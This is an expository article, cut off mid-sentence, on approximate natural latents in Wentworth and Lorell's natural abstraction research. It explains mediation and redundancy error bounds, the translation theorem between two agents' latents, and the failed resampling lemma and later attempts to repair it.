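# Approximate natural latents: shared concepts that hold up to a bounded error

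## What is an approximate natural latent, and why is the approximation needed?

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for everything two or more parts of the world have in common and that an observer can determine from any one part alone. Temperature, the standard example, accounts for what two distant pockets of a gas share and can be measured in either one. John Wentworth and David Lorell introduced the idea in 2023 in *Natural Latents: The Math*, as part of an effort to determine when two minds with different pictures of the world must still share a concept. Real systems almost never meet both conditions of this definition exactly, so an approximate natural latent is allowed to violate each condition by at most a specified error, ε.

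### Two models of one world

Suppose Alice and Bob live in the same environment and assign about the same odds to everything they can check. Their internal models may still have nothing in common. In a toy example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Alice models a long run of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a big, complicated neural network. Alice's model contains a variable for the die's bias, and the question is whether Bob's network must also contain it in some form.

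Agreement on predictions does not settle this, because models with exactly the same testable predictions can have radically different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, connect this difficulty with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularised the point. They also give reasons to think that the internal structures often match in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be hopeless if they did not already divide the world into much the same categories as adults. Neural networks seem to contain representations of human concepts, and engineers have had some success in grafting and merging them. This evidence does not guarantee a match, so Wentworth and Lorell want a test that Alice can run on her own model, without looking inside Bob's, to ensure that her variable is a function of his.

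The question comes out of the natural abstraction agenda, Wentworth's research programme on the hypothesis that a wide range of minds, human and artificial, settle on roughly the same high-level summaries of the world. This matters for AI alignment because people's values are about the things these summaries describe. As *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out, people cared about friends and trees long before anyone knew of quantum fields. A machine meant to pursue human goals needs its own version of those concepts built into its goals. Researchers trying to interpret a neural network face the same translation problem, since they have to match something inside the network to something outside it that a person would recognise.

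### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob both predict X1 and X2, which are called the observables. A latent, Λ, is a variable that an agent adds to its model of them. Since the two agents already agree on the probabilities of the observables, *Natural Latents: The Math* defines a latent entirely by P[Λ|X], the probability distribution of Λ given the observables. If Λ is the average energy of a gas, the arrangement of particles determines its value. If Λ is the bias of a die, the rolls leave a range of plausible values, and P[Λ|X] describes how likely each one is.

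The theory uses quantities measured in bits. The entropy H(Λ) is the average uncertainty about Λ, which is one bit for a fair coin. The conditional entropy H(Λ|X1) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after learning X1, and it is zero exactly when X1 determines Λ. The mutual information I(X1;X2) = H(X1) − H(X1|X2) is how much learning one observable reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. Its conditional form, I(X1;X2|Λ), is the information the two still share once Λ is known. The KL divergence D(P‖Q), the average under P of log₂(P/Q), measures how poorly a distribution Q approximates the true distribution P, and is zero only when the two are equal.

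Consider two chunks of a gas, some distance apart, at equilibrium in a fixed container. Let X1 and X2 be the exact positions and velocities of the particles in each chunk, and let Λ be the temperature. Someone who doesn't know the temperature can learn about the second chunk by measuring the first, because if the particles in one are fast, those in the other are probably fast too. Once they know the temperature, measuring the first chunk tells them nothing more about the second, because chaos has removed every other correlation between the two. This condition, that X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, is called mediation. The second condition, redundancy, is that each observable alone gives all there is to know about the latent. The gas meets it because the temperature can be measured from either chunk.

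Mediation requires Λ to contain everything the chunks share, and redundancy requires it to contain nothing about one chunk that the other lacks. The complete state of the first chunk satisfies mediation, because given X1, nothing is left for X1 to add about X2. But it falls far short of redundancy, because it includes many details that the second chunk lacks. A single bit for whether the gas is above 50 °C satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because it leaves out some of what the chunks share. Temperature satisfies both conditions, at least to a good approximation.

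### The exact case

If there is no error and each observable fully determines the latent, then there are functions f1 and f2 such that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. Some feature of X1 always equals some feature of X2, which Wentworth and Lorell call a deterministic constraint. The mediation condition also requires X1 and X2 to be independent given the value of that feature. The converse holds too, so an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them.

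A small example makes the structure visible. Each cell below holds the probability of one pair of values.

| | X2 = a | X2 = b | X2 = c | X2 = d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X1 = 1** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 2** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 3** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **X1 = 4** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The distribution splits into two blocks. Each value of X1 and each value of X2 belongs to exactly one block, and within a block X1 and X2 are independent. The natural latent is the block label. Seeing a 1 or a 2 reveals the label, as does seeing an a or a b. Each observable has two bits of entropy, one for the shared label and one private to that observable.

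A little noise can destroy an exact natural latent by making pairs of values possible that previously had probability zero. Let X1 be a fair bit and X2 a copy of it. Their joint probability table has two nonzero blocks of one cell each, the bit itself is an exact natural latent, and the mutual information is 1 bit. Now suppose that, with probability 0.01, an independent fair bit replaces the copy. Half of these replacements match X1 by chance, so X2 differs from X1 only one time in two hundred. But all four pairs of values are now possible, with probability 0.4975 for each match and 0.0025 for each mismatch. Suppose some feature f1(X1) still equals some feature f2(X2) with certainty. X1 = 0 can occur with either value of X2, so f2(0) and f2(1) must both equal f1(0). They must both equal f1(1) for the same reason, so the shared feature is constant. A constant leaves X1 and X2 as dependent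 as they were, so it can't mediate between them, and there is no exact natural latent.

If two bits agree 99.5 percent of the time instead of always, their mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955. Under an exact theory, these bits would have no concept in common, which is absurd.

The gas example has the same problem. *Natural Latents: The Math* describes two chunks of gas as independent given the pressure and temperature only to a very tight approximation. The chunks also give slightly different temperatures, because their average energies differ slightly. Rounding to the nearest degree doesn't fix this, because every rounding scheme has boundaries between values. If the gas is near 20.5 degrees, one chunk can round to 20 and the other to 21.

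In the noisy bit example, Λ = X1 is an approximate natural latent with ε of about 0.045 bits. Mediation holds exactly, because X1 and X2 share no further information once X1 is known. Redundancy holds exactly for X1, which determines Λ, but for X2 it has an error of H(X1|X2), about 0.045 bits. A constant latent has no redundancy error but a mediation error of 0.955 bits. As noise increases, the error for Λ = X1 grows gradually, whereas under the exact theory even slight noise rules out a natural latent. The constant latent's error shrinks, and the two errors are equal, at half a bit each, when noise replaces the copy about 22 percent of the time.

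### What ε measures

Each condition amounts to a claim that the joint distribution factors in a certain way. For mediation the claim is P[X1,X2,Λ] = P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ]. Wentworth and Lorell define the error as the KL divergence between the true distribution and its factorised form, so that mediation holds to within ε when

D(P[X1,X2,Λ] ‖ P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ]) ≤ ε.

P[Λ] cancels from the ratio inside the logarithm, leaving the definition of I(X1;X2|Λ). The mediation error is therefore the information that X1 and X2 still share once the latent is known.

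Redundancy comes in two versions. The original, which defines a *stochastic* natural latent, requires that X2 add almost no information about Λ once X1 is known, and vice versa. Its errors are I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2). The stricter version, from *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), requires each observable to nearly determine Λ, and its errors are H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2). The same KL recipe gives these entropies when it is applied to two copies of Λ. For H(Λ|X1), the requirement is that X1 mediate between the copies. Because the copies are always equal, they stay correlated given X1 if X1 leaves any uncertainty about Λ. The ratio inside the logarithm of the KL divergence reduces to 1/P[Λ|X1], and the average of that logarithm is H(Λ|X1).

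The stochastic and deterministic versions differ in whether they allow noise in Λ. If an unrelated coin flip is added to Λ, the stochastic errors stay the same, since neither observable has any information about the coin, but each deterministic redundancy error rises by one bit. The bias of a die behaves similarly even with nothing added, because a thousand rolls determine only about the first digit and leave the later digits uncertain. A deterministic natural latent is always a stochastic one at the same ε, because Λ cannot share more information with X2, given X1, than there is uncertainty about Λ given X1. In the exact case, the difference hardly matters, because the block label works whenever a noisy latent does. Whether something similar holds in the approximate case was a harder question, and the first proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*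 (2025), contained an invalid step.

Someone who always guesses the likeliest value of a discrete variable is wrong with probability at most half its conditional entropy in bits. For the noisy bit, whose error is 0.045 bits, this standard bound is about 0.023, and the true probability is 0.005. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" only as low conditional entropy. This definition does not require a function that gives the right value with high probability, but for discrete variables the bound guarantees that one exists. A small ε is a stronger condition than a low rate of mistakes. If Λ is a thousand bits long and the best guess is wrong only one time in a hundred, the conditional entropy can still be around ten bits.

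A small error ε means little unless it is also small compared with the mutual information I(X1;X2) between the observables. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives two flips of a coin of unknown bias as a case with no good natural latent, because one flip is far too little data to estimate the bias. Yet if every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two flips share only about 0.08 bits, so a constant latent has an error of about 0.08 bits even though it carries no information about the flips. When ε is much smaller than the mutual information, a deterministic natural latent must hold about as many bits as the observables share, because the chain rule for information puts its entropy H(Λ) between I(X1;X2) − ε and I(X1;X2) + 2ε. Not every system allows errors this small, and *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives a lower limit on the errors for Gaussian variables.

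### What approximation added to the agenda

*Natural Latents: The Math* calls approximation "a major piece missing previously". A March 2023 review of the agenda, *Natural Abstractions* by Chan, Lang and Jenner, had already pointed out this gap. The agenda's best-known result at the time was Wentworth's Telephone theorem, which concerns a chain of variables M1, M2, M3 and so on, each depending only on the one before, as when children whisper a message down a line. According to the theorem, any information about M1 that survives far down the chain is carried by deterministic constraints, which are summaries that take the same value at one step and the next with probability 1 in the limit.

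In the appendix to their review, Chan, Lang and Jenner warn against reading this too literally. Successive summaries may get ever closer while the probability that they are equal remains zero at every finite step. Inexact constraints can carry information over an infinite distance. They note that Wentworth had given this point its own section, but a later summary of the theorem left it out. They also object that the theorem doesn't bound the size of the surviving summary, although people, including Wentworth, had cited it as evidence that the summaries are small.

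The reviewers' broader complaint was about the use of infinite limits. They argued that the abstractions people use apply at finite distances. For example, the speed of a turning gear matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy. Wentworth agreed and replied that he had not yet known the best way to handle finite approximations. The appendix sketches one finite result, which Wentworth had described to the reviewers. Take n variables that carry information about a target Y, and delete them one at a time, always choosing the one whose deletion loses the most information about Y. The losses cannot add up to more than H(Y), so for any ε above H(Y)/n, there is a step at which deleting any one of the remaining variables would lose less than ε. This is an approximate form of redundancy, but the result does not include a mediation condition.

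The complaint about limits does not apply to natural latents. The observables are two specific, finite chunks of the world, each condition has a numerical error bound, and the theorems state their conclusions in terms of those bounds. Two other complaints in the review still apply. First, the definitions depend on how somebody divides the world into variables, and Wentworth and Lorell have to assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some way of splitting X into X1 and X2. Second, information theory does not account for how a mind encodes what it knows. If Bob's model stores the temperature in a form as scrambled as a good cipher, the conditional entropy of Alice's variable given his is still zero, but she may have no practical way to extract the temperature.

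## What do the theorems guarantee when the conditions hold only up to an error?

Suppose Bob's latent explains nearly everything X1 and X2 share, and X1 and X2 each nearly determine Alice's variable on their own. Then Bob's latent nearly determines Alice's variable, and the remaining uncertainty is at most the sum of the errors in those two conditions. Wentworth and Lorell call this theorem, the central one in the September 2025 paper, "Mediator Determines Redund". A mediator is a latent that satisfies mediation, and a redund is one that satisfies redundancy.

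Let Λ be a mediator with error ε_med, so that I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ ε_med. Let Λ' be a redund with error ε_red, so that H(Λ'|X1) and H(Λ'|X2) are both at most ε_red. Then

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains the idea with the analogy of a pipe. If the pipe is the only route by which information can pass between X1 and X2, anything present at both ends must have gone through it. The errors correspond to leaks in the pipe.

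### A proof in three lines

Learning X1 on top of Λ reduces the uncertainty about Λ' by the amount of information that X1 adds, so

H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1,Λ).

The last term is at most H(Λ'|X1), because extra knowledge never raises average uncertainty. For the other term, put X2 alongside Λ'. The pair has at least as much information about X1 as Λ' has by itself, and the chain rule splits that information in two:

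I(Λ';X1|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|X2,Λ).

The final term is at most H(Λ'|X2), since X1 cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ' than X2 has left. Putting the pieces together gives

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2).

This version keeps the two redundancy errors separate, which can give a tighter bound. In the noisy-bits example, X2 differs from X1 one time in two hundred. If X2 is the mediator and X1 the redund, the mediation error and H(X1|X1) are both zero, and H(X1|X2) is 0.045 bits. The bound on H(X1|X2) is therefore 0.045 bits, which is its exact value. The form with 2ε_red gives 0.09 bits.

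The proof does not require Λ to be redundant or Λ' to mediate. It also does not use resampling, so the failure of a resampling lemma in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* did not affect it.

### Adding up errors with diagrams

Wentworth and Lorell prefer to prove such results with Bayes nets, diagrams in which arrows run into each variable from its "parents". A Bayes net usually defines a distribution, but they use one to claim that an existing distribution's joint probability equals the product of each variable's probability given its parents. The diagram for mediation has arrows from Λ to X1 and from Λ to X2. KL divergence measures the error of any diagram, as it does for mediation.

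The diagram proof in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* starts from the mediation diagram, with error ε_med. Attach a copy of Λ' as a child of X1. This adds at most H(Λ'|X1) to the error, because the other variables cannot tell more about Λ' than X1 leaves unknown. Attach a second copy to X2, at a cost of at most H(Λ'|X2). The result is the chain

Λ' ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ'.

Dropping X1 and X2 from the chain cannot increase the error, and it leaves Λ' ← Λ → Λ'. The error of this diagram is H(Λ'|Λ), so the three errors add up to the same bound as before.

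Longer proofs have to merge several diagrams, and *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* introduces the "Frankenstein rule" for doing this. Suppose a distribution satisfies two diagrams over the same variables, and the variables can be ordered so that no arrow in either diagram points backwards. Then the distribution also satisfies any hybrid that takes each variable's incoming arrows from one diagram or the other. If the distribution satisfies the two diagrams only approximately, the hybrid's error is at most the sum of their errors. This is because the chain rule splits a diagram's error into one term per variable, which measures how much the earlier variables reveal about that variable beyond what its parents reveal. The hybrid takes each variable's term from the diagram that supplied its arrows, and the terms left out are never negative.

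For example, suppose each of three dice shares at most ε bits with the other two combined. This gives three diagrams, each with a different die standing alone and an arrow between the other two. If we take each die's incoming arrows from the diagram where it stands alone, we get a hybrid with no arrows, which represents all three dice as independent. Adding the errors bounds the hybrid's error at 3ε, or nε for n dice. Counting term by term lowers the bound for three dice to 2ε, because the first die in the ordering has nothing before it and contributes no error.

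If every distribution that exactly fits one diagram also fits another, the second diagram's error is no larger than the first's. The post originally listed several special cases of this rule, and one of them, about reordering variables within a fully connected group, was wrong. The general rule dates from October 2024.

### Smallest mediator, largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies to it twice. Let Λ be a natural latent whose errors are all at most ε.

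If M is another mediator, with error δ, then H(Λ|M) ≤ δ + 2ε because Λ is a redund. Every mediator with a small error therefore approximately determines Λ, which makes Λ approximately the smallest mediator. In the gas, the complete history of all the particles between the two chunks is also a mediator, but it is an enormous variable, and the temperature is approximately a function of it.

Since Λ is a mediator, any other redund R with errors δ, such as the bit for whether the gas is above 50 °C, satisfies H(R|Λ) ≤ ε + 2δ. Anything that can be worked out from each observable separately can therefore be worked out from Λ up to that error, so Λ is approximately the largest redund.

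If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent with errors of at most ε, both comparisons apply, so each latent leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call such latents approximately isomorphic. The bound is informative only if 3ε is well below the entropy of the latents, because the uncertainty left about a latent can never exceed its entropy.

Wentworth and Lorell also take these two properties as a hint about which concepts real systems will use. A system that must predict one observable from another through a narrow channel has a reason to keep the smallest mediator, while one that must not depend on any single input has a reason to track the largest redund. The theorem does not prove either claim, because it contains no model of learning or limited bandwidth.

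### Alice's guarantee and its converse

Alice can now test whether her latent ΛA is natural, with redundancy error ε_red. If it is, and if Bob agrees with her about the observables and his latent ΛB mediates between them with error ε_med, then H(ΛA|ΛB) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red. She doesn't need to know anything else about his model. The same reasoning applies if Bob is a future physicist. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly and a new theory's latents explain how those parts are related, then a natural latent of the old theory must be approximately a function of the new theory's variables.

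Conversely, among latents that mediate, only natural ones give Alice this guarantee. The proof uses the fact that Bob can choose X1 itself as his latent, since X1 is an exact mediator, like the complete state of one gas chunk. So is X2. Suppose Alice has a guarantee that every exact mediator leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about ΛA. Applying it to X1 and X2 gives H(ΛA|X1) ≤ δ and H(ΛA|X2) ≤ δ, which is the redundancy condition with error δ. In the other direction, if the redundancy errors are at most δ, every exact mediator leaves at most 2δ bits of uncertainty about ΛA. The error bounds in the necessary and sufficient conditions therefore differ by at most a factor of two.

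The converse is about what Alice can guarantee in advance. A latent that isn't natural may still translate well into a particular Bob's model, and few minds would use the raw state of one chunk of gas as their only concept for relating it to another.

An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, used stochastic latents and needed an additional assumption. Alice's and Bob's models each specify how their own latent depends on X, but not how the two latents are related once X is known, so the theorem can fail. For example, Bob's latent could include a fair coin flip, and Alice's latent could be a bit that equals a bit of X1 if the coin lands tails and its opposite if heads. By itself, Alice's bit is pure noise, so it passes the stochastic redundancy test. Combined with Bob's coin flip, it reveals the bit of X1, which may be missing from the rest of Bob's latent.

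To exclude such cases, Wentworth and Lorell assumed that the two latents are independent given X. Alice can arrange this by replacing her latent with a fresh draw from its distribution given X. Even then, they could conclude only that Bob's latent has nearly all the information about X that Alice's has, since it cannot be used to predict the noise in hers. The deterministic version needs no assumption about how the two latents are related, because Alice's model alone determines H(Λ'|X1) and H(Λ'|X2), and Bob's alone determines I(X1;X2|Λ). Alice's scrambled bit fails the deterministic test because a full bit of uncertainty about it remains given X1.

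### The median of a thousand coin flips

Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is the face that came up more often, with a tie counting as heads. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. X1 and X2 are the two batches, Λ is the bias, and Λ' is the median of the first batch. How well does the bias determine the median?

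The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so H(Λ'|X1) is also zero. The second batch usually has the same median, but not always. H(Λ'|X2) depends only on the number of heads in each batch, so a short program can calculate it by summing over the 1,001² combinations. Wentworth and Lorell get 0.058 bits. A rough estimate agrees with this. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is substantially uncertain only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then at most one bit.

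With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the stated theorem guarantees that the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, is at most about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise, lowers the bound to 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

The median is a redund but not a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, because each gives a decent estimate of the bias, and the median accounts for less than one of those bits. Its mediation error is about 2.9 bits. Carol can still be sure that anyone whose latent mediates between the batches can nearly recover the median, because redundancy is enough to guarantee translation. A redund that also mediates leaves out almost nothing that the observables share. The converse theorem singles out natural latents only because it assumes that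 Alice's latent mediates.

### More than two observables

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* calls a latent weakly redundant if all the observables but one give about as much information about it as the full set, whichever one is missing. A latent is strongly redundant if any single observable gives about that much. The two conditions are the same for two observables but very different for a thousand. The bias of a die is weakly redundant over 1,000 rolls, because 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate. The temperature of a bucket of water is strongly redundant, because a thermometer gives the same reading anywhere in the bucket.

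For many observables, the converse theorem yields only weak redundancy. Bob can always use all the observables but one as his latent, since that leaves nothing for the last one to be correlated with. He can't generally use just one observable, because knowing one die roll does not make the others independent.

Weak redundancy gives poor bounds. The proof builds one diagram for each observable and merges all n with the Frankenstein rule, which adds up their errors. Wentworth and Lorell called the resulting bound "somewhat unimpressive" when they published it. Strong redundancy avoids this problem because we can apply the two-variable theorem to any two observables and ignore the rest. But few latents are strongly redundant over small pieces of data. The usual remedy is to group the observables. For example, if a die is rolled 1,000 times, the first 500 rolls become X1 and the last 500 become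 X2, so the proof adds two redundancy errors instead of a thousand. However, each half gives a less precise estimate of the latent than 999 rolls would.

Whether this helps depends on the latent, as two examples with exact mediation show. In the first, the latent is the median of a single run of 1,000 flips of Carol's coin, and each flip is a separate observable. The second is a test case from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, in which 24 instruments measure a hidden quantity θ. θ has a standard normal distribution, and each measurement adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Because θ is continuous, its errors are the stochastic kind. Each table cell gives the number of errors, the size of each in bits, and the resulting bound.

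| Source of the estimate | Median of 1,000 flips | θ from 24 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| One observable | 2 × 0.81 = 1.6 | 2 × 2.14 = 4.3 |
| Half of them | 2 × 0.041 = 0.08 | 2 × 0.49 = 0.99 |
| All but one | 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0 | 24 × 0.030 = 0.73 |

The median has only one bit of entropy, so a bound of one bit or more is useless, but grouping the flips into halves makes the theorem's bound useful. The measurements contain about 3.3 bits of information about θ. For θ, the bound from single measurements is again useless, and the bound from halves is slightly worse than the one from weak redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell write that grouping "typically provides much better error bounds", which is true for the median but not in general.

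Extra precision can also ruin a latent. If the latent is the exact frequencies of the die's faces over the 1,000 rolls, rather than the die's bias, anyone who knows it and 999 of the rolls can deduce the last roll by finding which face is one short. The rolls are then far from independent given the latent, so mediation fails. Weak redundancy fails too, because 999 rolls do not determine the exact frequencies. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the subtlest mistakes with natural latents tend to be of this kind. The bias works as a stochastic latent because its uncertain later digits contain no information about individual rolls.

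Redundancy can also fall between weak and strong. A reader commenting on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* proposes defining redundancy over any chosen collection of subsets, and looking for latents that many small subsets each determine. This definition would suit agents who each see a different but overlapping part of the data.

### What has to hold exactly

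The theorem has an error term for mediation and one for each redundancy condition, but none for agreement on observables. Alice and Bob must assign exactly the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2, because the proof combines her redundancy with his mediation inside a single distribution. If their predictions differ even slightly, the inequality no longer applies as stated, and small differences can sometimes lead to large failures. Alice and Bob may disagree about everything other than X1 and X2.

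Both latents must also be defined over the same X1 and X2. A latent that makes the left half of a container independent of the right half may not do the same for the top and bottom. If Bob's latent mediates between the top and bottom while Alice's is natural over left and right, the theorem does not establish a relation between the two latents. Wentworth and Lorell typically picture the parts as separated in space or time, though the mathematics does not require this.

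Bob's ΛB stands for all the latents he uses to explain how X1 and X2 are related. Alice's temperature must be approximately a function of that whole collection, but it may not correspond to any one variable in his model.

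## Does a noisy natural latent imply a nearly deterministic one?

If two observables have a stochastic natural latent, they also have a deterministic one whose total error is at most a constant multiple of the original's. David Lorell proved this in August 2026 with the help of language models, a year after he and Wentworth published a proof that turned out to be wrong.

### Why convert a noisy latent?

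Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data than deterministic ones. Their three errors, I(X1;X2|Λ), I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2), have the same form, with a different variable as the mediator in each. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* therefore suggests searching a dataset for any three variables that each nearly mediate between the other two. But a latent found this way may be very noisy, and Alice's guarantee of translation covers only latents that each observable nearly determines.

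In the exact case, Carol can throw away the noise and keep the block label. In the approximate case, there may be no clear boundary between signal and noise. In her two batches of 1,000 coin flips, for example, the later digits of the coin's bias get gradually less certain. If she rounds the bias coarsely, each batch nearly determines the rounded value, but the batches still share information that it leaves out. If she rounds it finely, the rounded value captures nearly all the shared information, but each batch no longer nearly determines it.

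For Carol's coin, there is a good compromise. The bias itself has no mediation error and redundancy errors of about half a bit each, for a total of 1 bit. We can get a deterministic latent by sorting the first batch's share of heads into about 20 bins, each some eight percentage points wide near one half and narrower towards the ends. The bin has a mediation error of about 0.53 bits. The first batch determines it exactly, and the second leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The total is 1.25 bits, only a quarter more than for the noisy latent.

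In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists to within ε, a deterministic one exists to within roughly ε. A bound of 2ε or 3ε would be good enough, but it had to hold for errors of any size and shrink to zero along with ε. Without such conditions the problem is trivial, because a constant is a deterministic natural latent if ε is large enough.

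### The proof of August 2025

Four months later, Wentworth and Lorell announced that they had solved the problem themselves, with a bound of about 9ε. A reader of their post gave the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy (X1) and whether you have goose pimples (X2). The temperature explains the connection between them, and once you know one, the other adds almost no information about the temperature. But neither determines the exact temperature, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic one.

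The first step of the proof was to resample the latent from one observable. This replaces the real temperature with a new one, Λ', drawn from the distribution P[Λ|X1], where X1 is the mirror. Since Λ' depends only on the mirror, your skin gives no further information about Λ' once the mirror is known, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. Wentworth and Lorell relied on a lemma that bounds the other redundancy error, I(Λ';X1|X2), by 9ε.

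The same lemma also appeared to bound the mediation error. After resampling, the joint distribution is P[X1] P[X2|X1] P[Λ'|X1], in which X2 and Λ' have identical roles. We get the same distribution whether we resample the latent from X1 or keep the latent and resample X2 from X1. Applying the lemma to the second version gives I(X1;X2|Λ') ≤ 9ε.

The second step was to improve Λ' until it was Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could reduce one of its three errors without increasing another. Using calculus, Wentworth and Lorell found that when one redundancy error of such a latent is zero, any two values of the latent that can occur with the same value of X1 must give exactly the same distribution for X2. Merging those values therefore makes none of the errors worse. After all such mergers, each value of X1 goes with only one value of the latent, so X1 determines the latent. H(Λ|X2) then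 equals I(Λ;X1|X2), so the remaining redundancy error is at most 9ε in the deterministic sense too.

For the bathroom, the result would probably be two temperature ranges, one where the mirror fogs and one where it doesn't. This works only if goose pimples appear over about the same range. The proof doesn't show how to find the merged latent, because it relies on an optimum existing without constructing one. It also assumes that every combination of values of X1 and X2 has positive probability.

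Resampling was essential to the argument. When Wentworth and Lorell earlier optimised latents numerically without resampling, the values often could not be merged in this way.

### Where the resampling lemma failed

The factor of nine came from a geometric argument in Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). The argument represents each distribution as a point whose coordinates are the square roots of its probabilities. When two distributions P and Q are close enough, D(P‖Q), measured with natural logarithms, is about twice the squared distance between their points. Distances obey the triangle inequality, but KL divergence does not. The proof went from the resampled distribution to its factorised form in three steps, each with a squared length corresponding to an error of at most ε. The total distance is therefore at most three times the bound on a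 single step, and squaring it gives 9ε.

To make the distributions close enough, the proof first diluted the latent. The diluted latent equals Λ with a small probability and is blank otherwise. This multiplies all the errors by the same small number, so any counterexample to the lemma could be turned into one with errors as small as you like. It therefore seemed enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors, where the distance approximation was reliable.

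Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake in October 2025. The approximation requires the ratio of P to Q to be close to 1 for each outcome, but dilution shrinks both probabilities without changing their ratio. If P makes a rare outcome a hundred times as likely as Q does, the true divergence stays about 2.2 times the approximate one, no matter how rare the outcome becomes.

Gillen and Harwood were working through the proof to improve its bound when they found a distribution for which resampling multiplied the error by more than ten. Gillen spent a day looking for a numerical bug before concluding that the lemma was false. Wentworth and Lorell had found similar cases earlier and attributed them to rounding. Higher-precision calculations confirmed the counterexample. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood then strengthened it until the ratio of errors grew without limit. In one version,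 some outcomes had probabilities of about 10⁻⁹⁰.

For example, let X1 be whether a machine has a rare fault, which occurs with probability m. Let X2 be an alarm that sounds half the time when there is a fault and never otherwise, and let Λ be a copy of the alarm. Λ mediates exactly between X1 and X2, and X2 determines Λ. The only error is I(Λ;X2|X1), which is m bits, because the alarm is a fair coin flip when there is a fault and certain when there isn't.

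Resampling Λ from X1 amounts to installing a second alarm, which flips its own coin when there is a fault. With probability m/4, there is a fault, the first alarm is silent and the second one sounds. An observer who had heard only silence thought a fault very unlikely and now knows there is one, which is worth log₂(2/m) bits. I(Λ';X1|X2) is therefore about (m/4) log₂(2/m), and it exceeds the original error by a factor that grows as m shrinks. For m = 10⁻¹² the factor is about 10, and for m = 10⁻³⁰ it is about 25. (The false alarm without a fault has probability zero here, but a tiny positive probability would change almost nothing.)

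The example shows that resampling can ruin a good latent, but it does not refute the conjecture, because Λ was already deterministic to within m bits before resampling. KL divergence averages over the true distribution, so it barely penalizes a model for assigning too much probability to events that almost never happen. After resampling, those events do happen, and the penalty for assigning them almost no probability can be very large.

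Within a few updates to their comment thread on the flaw, Wentworth and Lorell thought there was a more than 80 percent chance that it was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory". Their central translation theorem still held, but they no longer had a result connecting stochastic latents to it.

### Repairs that stopped short

They first tried to repair the proof by counting only errors in predictions about the observables, leaving out errors about the latent itself. This made some sense for mediation but made the redundancy conditions trivial. With help from a language model, they then proved a bound for resampling twice, first from X1 and then from X2. The KL divergence from the original distribution to the twice-resampled one is at most the sum of the two original redundancy errors. In the alarm example, this divergence is about 0.86m bits, within the limit of m. But the bound uses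 an average over the original distribution, whereas the lost lemma needs an average over the resampled one, in which the second alarm can sound by itself.

Changing the measure of error was more successful. For two distributions U and V with average M = (U + V)/2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JS(U,V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M).

Because M includes half of each distribution, neither can give any outcome more than twice the probability M does, so the divergence never exceeds one bit. Its square root is a true distance, so it satisfies the triangle inequality exactly. Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) uses this to recover the lemma. Let ε1, ε2 and ε_med be the original errors under the new measure, where ε1 is the redundancy error that resampling from X1 removes. The resampled latent then has a second redundancy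 error of at most (2√ε1 + √ε2)² and a mediation error of at most (2√ε1 + √ε_med)². Both are at most five times the sum of the original errors.

If the three errors are equal, each bound is nine times the original error, the same factor as in the failed proof. For the alarm, the error is about 0.31m before resampling and 0.28m after, however small m is.

This repair covers only the resampling step, since Wentworth and Lorell had worked out the merging step for KL divergence. Lorell was also unsure whether Jensen-Shannon divergence was the right measure for the theory. KL divergence has a clear meaning, which is how much worse prediction or compression gets when using the wrong distribution. A reader argued that this is what should matter to a mind choosing how to model the world.

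Gillen and Harwood went back to KL divergence and tried to prove the conjecture directly. They began with constants and copies, which are available for any pair of observables. A constant has a total error of I(X1;X2), a copy of X1 has H(X1|X2), and a copy of X2 has H(X2|X1). There is therefore always a deterministic natural latent with a total error of at most

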